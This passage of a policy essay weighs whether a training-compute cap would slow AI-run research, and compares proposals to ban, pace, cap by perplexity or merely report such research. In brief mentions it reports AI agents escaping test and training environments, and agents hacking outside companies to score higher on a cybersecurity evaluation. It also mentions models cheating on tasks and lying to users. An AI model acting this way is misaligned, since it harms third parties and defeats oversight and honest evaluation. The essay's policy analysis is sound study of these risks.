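| Transformer | Basic design of current language models | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 5,000 |
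| FlashAttention | Does a central calculation faster, with the same result | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 320 |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 106 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size against quantity of data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1.9 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Saves more memory, by compression | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 0.5 |

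Even ideas that take a small cluster a full year to develop can be worth the compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse. It attributes part of the difference to three techniques: multi-head latent attention, a "mixture of experts" design that uses only part of the model for each token, and lower-precision arithmetic. By Barnett's estimates, the experiments behind them took about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or two years on the small cluster. However, some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and its developers confirmed that the techniques worked together by doing a full-sized training run, which the MIRI draft would ban.

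The figure of 200 projects overstates how many would succeed, because Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers and left out failures and false starts. If nine in ten ideas failed, and each failure used as much compute as a success, 200 projects would yield 20 useful results. He also left out the earlier research each paper built on and later tests of the ideas at larger scale.

The AI researchers need chips too, and using half of the cluster to run them would halve the budget for experiments. A project could avoid this by renting access to a model that runs in a registered facility, which would leave all 16 chips for experiments. It could also run several small clusters. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

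Registered chips could support far more research if inspectors checked only the size of each run and not the number of runs. Ten thousand H100s at the same 40% utilization would supply about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for more than 12,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the draft starts to require approval. Barnett also considered capping each developer's total compute, for example at 10^21 FLOP a month. A developer could then complete only a dozen projects a year at 10^21 FLOP each, however many chips it owned.

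### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Barnett counted innovations without weighting them by importance, and a few may have contributed most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to measure how much each one contributed. It starts from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies that language model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

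Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older equivalents, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same quality. Most replacements less than doubled the computation needed. The complete modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design that came before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

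In Gundlach and colleagues' runs at several sizes, the transformer's lead over the LSTM kept growing, but transformers with modern and with 2017-era components improved at almost the same rate as computation grew. The gain from the newer components therefore depends little on scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. At that size, they estimated that the transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352, the better balance between model size and data by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, which multiply to roughly 3,400.

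Two ideas that become more valuable with scale account for most of this total, so Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Without large runs, developers can't benefit fully from such ideas, and researchers may never notice which ideas improve with scale.

The second of these problems may be smaller than it sounds. The transformer was already six times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a few seconds. Anyone who trained both designs at several small sizes could have seen the gap widening, as Gundlach and colleagues did. The Chinchilla scaling laws are a counterexample. In small runs they give much the same result as the rule they replaced, and the difference appears only at larger scales. An AI system with a small cluster could probably have found the transformer but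 might well have missed the Chinchilla scaling laws.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the extreme case as a formula. If A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and C is capability, then

**C = min(A, T) × T**

Suppose a cap fixes T at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the run is too small to use the better algorithm.

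The same paper also argues in reply that companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting cap, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic groups with few chips already do. No one has tested how much there is to find, and agents that can run thousands of small experiments are well suited to the search.

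### Can more labour make up for a lack of chips?

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by its elasticity of substitution. A common formula assumes that this elasticity, σ, stays constant. With equal weights for the two inputs it reads

**R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

Here R is the pace of research, K is the compute for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. All three start at 1, and K stays at 1.

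If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and R approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2, so unlimited AI labour could at most double the pace of research. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(K × L), which has no ceiling, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the research.

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
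|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

Estimates from other industries are mostly below 1. Epoch AI researchers have cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit AI research to five or six times its present pace if it applied there. Davidson responded to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

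He doubts that factories are a good guide. The manufacturing studies compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by perhaps a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers might also be smarter and think faster. Laboratory staff also have options that a factory lacks, such as designing better experiments, shrinking them or stopping them early.

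Davidson also argues against holding compute fixed, because when training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of experiments near that size has fallen over the past decade. Davidson sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed as a result, which counts against the objection that only experiments near the size of the leading models matter.

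Finally, he finds any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible, because an elasticity of 0.5 would mean that trillions of superhuman researchers only double the pace. He thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range the bottleneck hardly matters until labour has grown many thousandfold. He still gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

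A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* criticised both sides for assuming that labour and compute are in balance today. A hypothetical world with all of today's chips but only one slow researcher shows the problem. If that researcher's output is the starting point, the formula at σ = 0.5 implies that no number of extra researchers could more than double it, which is absurd. Compute has grown faster than staff, so AI companies may be somewhat closer to this situation than the formula's equal weights suggest.

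### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip rental prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. If companies responded by shifting heavily towards compute, the two inputs can replace each other, and the size of the shift gives the elasticity. The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a bottleneck.

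Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that research depends on experiments close to the size of the leading models. They therefore measured research compute in units of each company's training runs. By that measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in this model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour adds nothing.

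Both answers come from the same 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The data on research compute matter most and are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. The two sources may define research and training differently, but the gap is so large that there is little reason to trust either elasticity.

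The difference matters because of how progress feeds on itself. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithmic efficiency A grows according to

**growth in A per year = θ × A^φ × R^λ**

The constant θ sets the speed of progress. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises R. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit whenever φ + λ exceeds 1, which is possible given existing evidence. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only when φ alone exceeds 1. But if φ exceeded 1, a fixed staff of people would also have produced runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

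A compute cap would ease the bottleneck in the pessimistic version. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, the ten thousand registered chips in the earlier example could complete about 126 runs of that size in a year, with approval. A company that spends months and most of its chips on one leading model can run very few experiments at full size. So researchers with registered chips might study models of the permitted size more thoroughly than anyone now studies the largest ones. A hidden cluster of 16 chips, however, would need five years for a single run at the cap.

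### Evidence from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, approaches the question without choosing an elasticity. It asks whether progress could sustain its own acceleration if training compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Under its assumptions that happens when

**return to research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency > 1**

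The points come from Epoch AI's capability index. The paper sets the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. It sets the third factor at 6.5, the number of points a model gains when effective compute rises by a factor of about 2.7. The middle factor, the proportional increase in researchers' productivity from each extra point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

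The best available estimate is that each one-point increase in a model's score raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is probably too high. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% per point, compounded.

This is less reassuring than it looks because the calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it instead grows tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, and everything else stays the same, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. According to the paper, the 9% is also an average over the past, and the figure is probably rising. On the other hand, if much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few ideas, the return to research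 is lower than either growth rate implies, and a cap would reveal the difference.

A METR experiment from July, described in the same paper, gives a more direct reason for doubt. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people have already worked to optimise. They found their first improvements cheaply, but gained almost nothing more once spending passed a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1%. The agents seem to have been limited by a lack of good ideas rather than a lack of chips. However, the agents' result comes from a single run, and better models could well keep improving at higher levels of spending.

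Forecasts differ widely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that fully automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one through software alone. Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably be strong, and gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a year. Tadepalli leaves the question open because his model counts only the chips that run AI researchers as compute. Neither probability assumes a cap on the size of training runs, which would presumably lower both.

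Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing estimates rest on shakier data than most people realise. A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, and no company has published such a trial.

### Progress without a new base model

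Everything above concerns better ways to train models. Developers can also improve existing models, and a cap on pretraining does not prevent this.

Post-training has produced some of the largest recent gains. According to *RL environments and RL for science*, from the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its models improved for 18 months through post-training alone. Ho lists an estimate that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Another estimate he lists puts the first reasoning models' gain on science and mathematics tests at the equivalent of about ten times the training compute. Reasoning models cost more to run, so part of this gain comes from shifting expense from training to inference.

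These advances took growing amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, so a separate limit on post-training would matter. The MIRI draft sets that limit at 10^23 FLOP, about what the small cluster could do in six months. This would stop a company from repeating its largest reinforcement learning runs but still allow many smaller ones on any open-weight model.

Changes to the software around a model need no training, as AIDE² showed. Running a model for longer or running more copies of it also needs none. A rough estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies that, for research, one point on the capability index is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies. The estimate combines two older studies that used different tasks, so it is little more than a guess. If it is about right, matching a model that scores ten points higher would take 4 to 20 times as many copies,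 which a large facility could run.

Existing models are also becoming more efficient to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate that better algorithms make inference about three times more efficient each year, not counting gains from cheaper chips. At that rate, the same hardware could run 27 times as many AI researchers after three years. The essay attributes most of this gain to distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train.

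But distillation helps small models catch up with their teachers. If a cap prevented better teachers, the gains from distillation would shrink as small models approached the level of the best existing models. Cheaper AI researchers add only labour. If the elasticity is low, the first few thousand would help, but another million would add almost nothing.

### Which progress would a cap slow?

A cap would slow progress that depends on larger base models, larger reinforcement learning runs, or designs that work better only above the permitted scale. It would do little to slow work on faster code, agent software or cheaper inference. New model designs that need around 10^23 FLOP of experiments are an intermediate case. Those experiments would take about six months on a hidden cluster and less than a day at a registered facility with ten thousand chips.

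Most gains from better data would also continue. Patel and Han found better data to be the largest source of efficiency in small runs, though they think filtering may matter less for large models. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that past improvements in data look like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, filtering the data differently, training a small model and comparing the results. New data is harder to get. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage would slow AI-driven progress but not stop it.

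The available estimates of efficiency gains in small runs are low. When Patel and Han changed data and model recipe together, efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year, less than the product of the two separate gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* interprets the results of Gundlach and colleagues as gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. It would take about 11 years of 1.5-fold gains, or five years of 2.5-fold gains, for a run at the 10^24 cap to match a 10^26 run that uses today's methods.

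AI labour would shorten both periods. At an elasticity of 0.5, where it can at most double the pace of research, the first would fall to just under six years and the second to two and a half. At an elasticity of one, a hundredfold increase in labour would cut the first to about a year and the second to about six months. These last two figures are too short because they don't account for ideas getting harder to find. But none of the four figures includes post-training or distillation from models that already exceed the cap, and both would shorten the time needed. The longer periods are more plausible for a few hidden clusters, which could do little experimentation above 10^22 FLOP. Companies that kept thousands of registered chips and remained free to experiment on them could move considerably faster.

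## Should AI-run research be banned, slowed or only reported?

A compute cap would leave AI-run research legal, even on the thousands of registered chips where it could achieve the most. Governments that agreed on a cap would therefore need a policy on the research too. Some people want to ban it. Others would slow it once it became dangerous, limit how capable the resulting models may be, or only make companies report how much of their research AI does. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and whether anyone could enforce a rule on research.

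### The case for a ban

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training, because better algorithms would let models keep improving within the compute limit. This reason applies to anyone who wants a cap to remain effective, whatever they think about the risk of human extinction.

The argument also applies to research by people, and the MIRI draft covers both kinds. Banning only AI-run research would return progress to the pace people can manage, and people produced most of the growth measured so far.

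MIRI also wants to stop anyone from training an AI that could automate the research. Scher and colleagues think such an AI might lead to one far smarter than people within months or a few years. During training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of weights that nobody can read, a model acquires goals its developers didn't write. Models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

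Many experts, they write, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Other industries, including nuclear power, take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. On this reasoning, a halt is justified despite very serious drawbacks, which they acknowledge. The halt could last for decades, the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers.

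A ban would also have to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years.

Part of this plan has become weaker since MIRI published the draft in November 2025. At that time, some independent experts gave median estimates between 2028 and 2033 for when AI could automate AI research. A year later, agents already run whole cycles of experiments, though people still choose most of the goals. A ban on training cannot remove existing models, so a ban today would also have to restrict inference.

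### Could AI do the safety research?

A halt like the one MIRI proposes would end when people had learned to make advanced AI safe. Existing models might do much of that work, so a ban on all AI-run research could make the halt far longer than necessary. The best evidence for this objection to a ban is Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Claude agents did far better in it than two human researchers and cost roughly $22 an hour. An exemption for safety research would let thousands of such agents work throughout the halt.

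Scher and colleagues argue that alignment research, the study of how to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, is too immature, and the problem too hard, for anyone to count on solving it in time. Anthropic's experiment partly supports this view. The agents had a numerical score to raise, yet their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Nobody has a comparable score for whether an AI more capable than its examiners has the right goals. Agents do worst on work that no program can grade, which may include much of alignment research.

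People would also have to check the results before relying on them. Anthropic's engineers already find that human review of AI-written code has become a bottleneck, and a flawed safety method is probably harder to spot than a flawed program. The models might also be untrustworthy. Anthropic writes that future models could find solutions that people have missed, but that today's rare failures could also compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. Anthropic is less certain about this than about almost anything else in its essay.

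Another difficulty is that safety research can produce better training methods. For example, a technique that lets a weak supervisor draw out a strong model's full ability is useful to anyone who wants a more capable model. Safety research and capabilities research would also use the same agents and chips, and much of the same code.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on keeping the two kinds of work apart. Let S be the years of safety research still needed at the pace people can manage, and C the years for which a cap would hold back dangerous models at that same pace. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of safety research by a, and the speed of research that weakens the cap by c. The halt lasts long enough if

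**S ÷ a < C ÷ c**

In an invented example, safety research needs 20 years without AI (S) and the cap holds for 15 (C), so the research finishes too late. If AI doubles the pace of both safety research and the research that weakens the cap, safety research takes 10 years but the cap holds for only 7.5, which is still too short. If an exemption lets AI double the pace of safety research alone, that research finishes five years before the cap fails. But if the exempt work also makes cap-weakening research 1.5 times as fast, the cap holds for only 10 years and the margin disappears.

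So an exemption could be very valuable, but it could be worthless if badly policed. It is easiest to defend for studies of existing models that need little new training, with people checking the results. It is still unclear whether agents can do the most important parts of alignment research.

### Preparing to slow down

Most of the recent political effort has gone into a milder idea, which its supporters call pacing. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Dario Amodei,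 Anthropic's chief executive.

The letter's signatories want governments to have the option of a slowdown, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They want this option because every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

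A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused model training in response. Altman later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

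Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. In an essay, Favaro and Clark write that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause, and that they expect Anthropic would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If only the cautious companies stopped, the least cautious would catch up, which could leave everyone less safe. One company could pause alone immediately, but they think this would mostly change which company was in the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, which is less conditional than the essay's position.

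The essay also acknowledges that an agreement would be difficult. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Past arms control treaties took decades of work on inspection and trust. The essay leaves open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes.

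The Council on Foreign Relations calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. It also predicts that self-improving AI will compress development from months to seconds. No measurements support such a speedup, because experiments take chips and time even when AI designs them.

Other critics distrust the motive behind Anthropic's call. Scientific American notes that it came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. A commercial motive is plausible, and a promise to stop if everyone else verifiably stops doesn't require Anthropic to do anything while nobody can verify that the others have stopped. But METR's staff examined the evidence inside the company and reached a similar view about research speeding up,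 so that claim doesn't rest on Anthropic's word alone.

### Slowing only above a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, tried to turn pacing into a policy. It complains that the letter doesn't specifically justify its claims and could cover almost any measure. IFP finds empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research, and notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect it by 2028. It considers the risks harder to measure, but serious enough to prepare for.

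Under IFP's proposal, governments would specify which kinds of AI-run research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Only if a company crossed a threshold would the government give it incentives to move chips and staff away from that research. Those resources would go either to wider use of existing AI, such as serving more customers or building new applications, or to work that makes further automation safer, including alignment research and better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

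This rule has the political advantage that people who doubt AI will ever dramatically speed up research can accept it, because they expect nobody to cross the threshold. People who do expect such a speedup get a response prepared in advance. IFP fears that without this preparation a frightened public would demand something cruder. It criticises broad measures like the proposed ban on new data centers, which would slow research but also stop people from using AI to solve other problems.

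IFP does not propose a number for the threshold, and existing measurements might not show when a company had passed it. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but the true multiple could have been 1.3 or 3. If the threshold were set at double the earlier pace, the company could already have passed it or still be well below it. IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to act if progress stayed exponential. If they would have only a few weeks, a rule that took effect at the threshold would come too late.

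The proposal also fits poorly with a compute cap. A cap is meant to stop models from getting much more capable, but IFP accepts that AI might improve much faster than today even while governments are pacing it. Moving chips from training to inference doesn't by itself slow AI-run research, because the AIs doing the research run on inference. A regulator would need to know whether those chips were being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

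### Limiting the models instead of the research

A government could leave research unrestricted and limit how capable the resulting systems may be. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

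OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its perplexity on a text of N tokens is

**perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)**

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. If it gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. At one in four, it is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

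In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

A perplexity limit accounts for better algorithms automatically. Under a compute cap, a developer whose methods become three times as efficient can train the equivalent of a run three times larger. Under a perplexity limit, the same developer reaches the permitted score with a third of the compute and then has to stop. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from compute efficiency. The employee was still unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing.

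But each gain in efficiency would make the limit easier to break. If the computation needed to reach the permitted score falls by two-thirds each year, after three years a violator would need one twenty-seventh as many chips to reach and exceed it. Companies that obeyed the limit could keep publishing the methods that made this possible. So although a perplexity limit removes much of a law-abiding company's reason to pursue more capable base models, inspectors would still have to worry about efficiency research, because others could use it to break the limit.

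Perplexity also does not measure many of the gains in what models can do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that as the basis for a limit it has drawbacks that a complete system of pacing would have to make up for. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would not reflect what models gain at that stage. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI made 18 months of progress on one base model, and a perplexity limit would have reflected none of it. Such a limit also would not reflect improvements in agent software, which need no training.

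Companies could also easily game the measure, for example by keeping text that resembles the test out of pretraining and teaching the same material in a later training stage. The score also includes no comparison with people, so someone would still have to decide which value is too far beyond human ability.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggest only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and says that this set it back against its competitors. This is its argument for a shared rule, and it's a fair one.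 A perplexity limit looks useful alongside a compute cap, but if it replaced the cap, it would leave post-training and agent software almost untouched.

### Reporting without restriction

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 about automated AI research and what to do about it. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

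Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it magnifies other risks because faster progress brings them closer, and 17 worried that institutions would not adapt in time. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Field and colleagues asked the researchers about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crosses them. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured some form of transparency. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often before the interviewer had raised it. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, more information about models that companies use only internally, and continued human oversight.

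The sceptics gave practical reasons. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, tends to become a poor measure of the danger it represents, while a vague one is hard to measure at all. Even a compiler, an ordinary program that turns code into chip instructions, can make AI run faster, so "self-improvement" has no obvious boundary. One company researcher called verification "a nightmare". Another said AI might pass a chosen limit without much happening, in which case a ban would have blocked useful progress without any benefit. A former company researcher saw an advantage in red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule is hard to argue with when a company under pressure wants an exception.

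These answers are useful for understanding the arguments but much less useful for judging how common each view is. Field and colleagues didn't choose a random sample, and they used Claude to classify the researchers' positions. The counts also differ depending on which part of the study is used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the study's chart of risk ratings to report that 14 of the 25 researchers considered automated research a serious or primary risk, while the study's summary gives 20.

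The interviews are also more than a year old. Some participants described agents that could handle tasks of one or two hours and looked ahead to 40-hour research projects. By June 2026, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. Some researchers who thought a limit premature in 2025 may have changed their minds.

Companies have started to report voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems so they can check the figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calls for something stronger, and criticises an earlier framework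 for lacking an audit process with binding gates, which are checks a company must pass before it continues.

Reporting alone does not slow research. A government that learns research has doubled in speed still has to decide how to respond, and under the most worrying forecasts it would have little time. Voluntary reporting is also weak because the most informative evidence is often what a company least wants to publish, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic illustrates.

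Under a compute cap, however, regulators would need reports to learn how fast efficiency is rising, so that they could lower the cap to offset the gains. If they assumed a threefold yearly gain, but AI had doubled the pace of research without their knowledge, their cap would be 27 times too high after three years. Even governments that reject any restriction on research would need good reports to set the cap.

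### Would AI want to improve itself?

Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a different argument against alarm in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Salib argues that a capable AI would have a reason not to improve itself, because a more capable AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that it would threaten people. This answers the usual worry that a capable AI would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

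Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more capable AI and gives it a copy of that goal. If the copied goal counts only the paper clips that the new AI makes, the two AIs will compete for steel, and the original will lose. To avoid this, the original would have to solve the alignment problem. Salib argues that this is about as hard for an AI as for people, so an AI that understood this would not try to improve itself.

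The outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a more capable successor. The order is dangerous if AI can improve itself before it can recognise the risk. Salib thinks safer orders are much more likely, since roughly human intelligence is enough to see the danger. He adds that AIs might cooperate to resist an arms race more easily than people do, and predicts that progress would level off for a time near human ability, at least if the choice were up to AIs.

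The main weakness of this argument as a reason to leave AI-run research alone is that people at AI companies have so far chosen the goals and told agents to pursue them. In the Weco AI experiment, an agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and nothing in the results suggests reluctance. Today's agents mostly improve other models or small test programs, so they have no obvious successor to fear. Salib may be right about what a future AI with its own goals would choose, but a compute cap has to deal first with the companies and governments that order the research. He doesn't oppose regulation either. If self-improvement is less likely than people assume, he would have regulators concentrate on other dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons.

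### What the United States and China have agreed

Restrictions on AI-run research would do little unless both the US and China took part. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

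US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

The two governments have announced no inspection system and no limits on training compute, AI-run research or model capabilities. They have not published a shared definition of the research they might restrict. "Human control" could mean anything from a ban on automated research to a requirement that a manager approve each project.

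IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also recommends tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give the country more time and leverage. These aims partly conflict. A larger lead would let American companies slow down at less risk, but would also give China reason to suspect that any limit on research was meant to keep it behind.

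## How could a rule say which AI-run research is forbidden?

Governments would have to define AI-run research before they could restrict it, which is hard because most of it is ordinary programming. To support a compute cap, the definition should cover work that gets more capability out of the same training compute, but exclude a student using a coding assistant. It also has to let engineers tell in advance whether a job is legal, and give inspectors something to measure.

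Treaty drafters and legislators have tried to define which AI-run research is forbidden. Article VIII of the MIRI draft treaty would restrict research, and members of Congress and the California Senate have announced bills on self-improving or superintelligent AI since August 2026. None of these proposals is law, and much of what the bills' sponsors have released is summary rather than legal text.

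A definition could depend on how much the AI does without a person, on the subject of the research, on its purpose, on the efficiency gain it produces or on the computing power it uses. Six jobs show how far these tests disagree:

- A program with no language model in it spends the night trying 100 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate (a hyperparameter search).
- A coding assistant fixes a bug that makes an engineer's training script crash.
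- An agent rewrites the chip code for a large training program, which then does the same arithmetic 20% faster.
- At an engineer's request, a model writes ten billion tokens of worked examples for training another model.
- A research agent rewrites its own software, without any training.
- A team of agents studies a safety problem and finds a method that also makes training more efficient.

The bug fix and the settings search have little effect on a cap. Faster chip code doesn't reduce the FLOP that training needs, but it makes hidden clusters more useful, since 16 chips running code that is 20% faster do the work of about 19. Better data, better agents and better training methods all weaken the cap, whatever the research was for.

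### How much the AI does without a person

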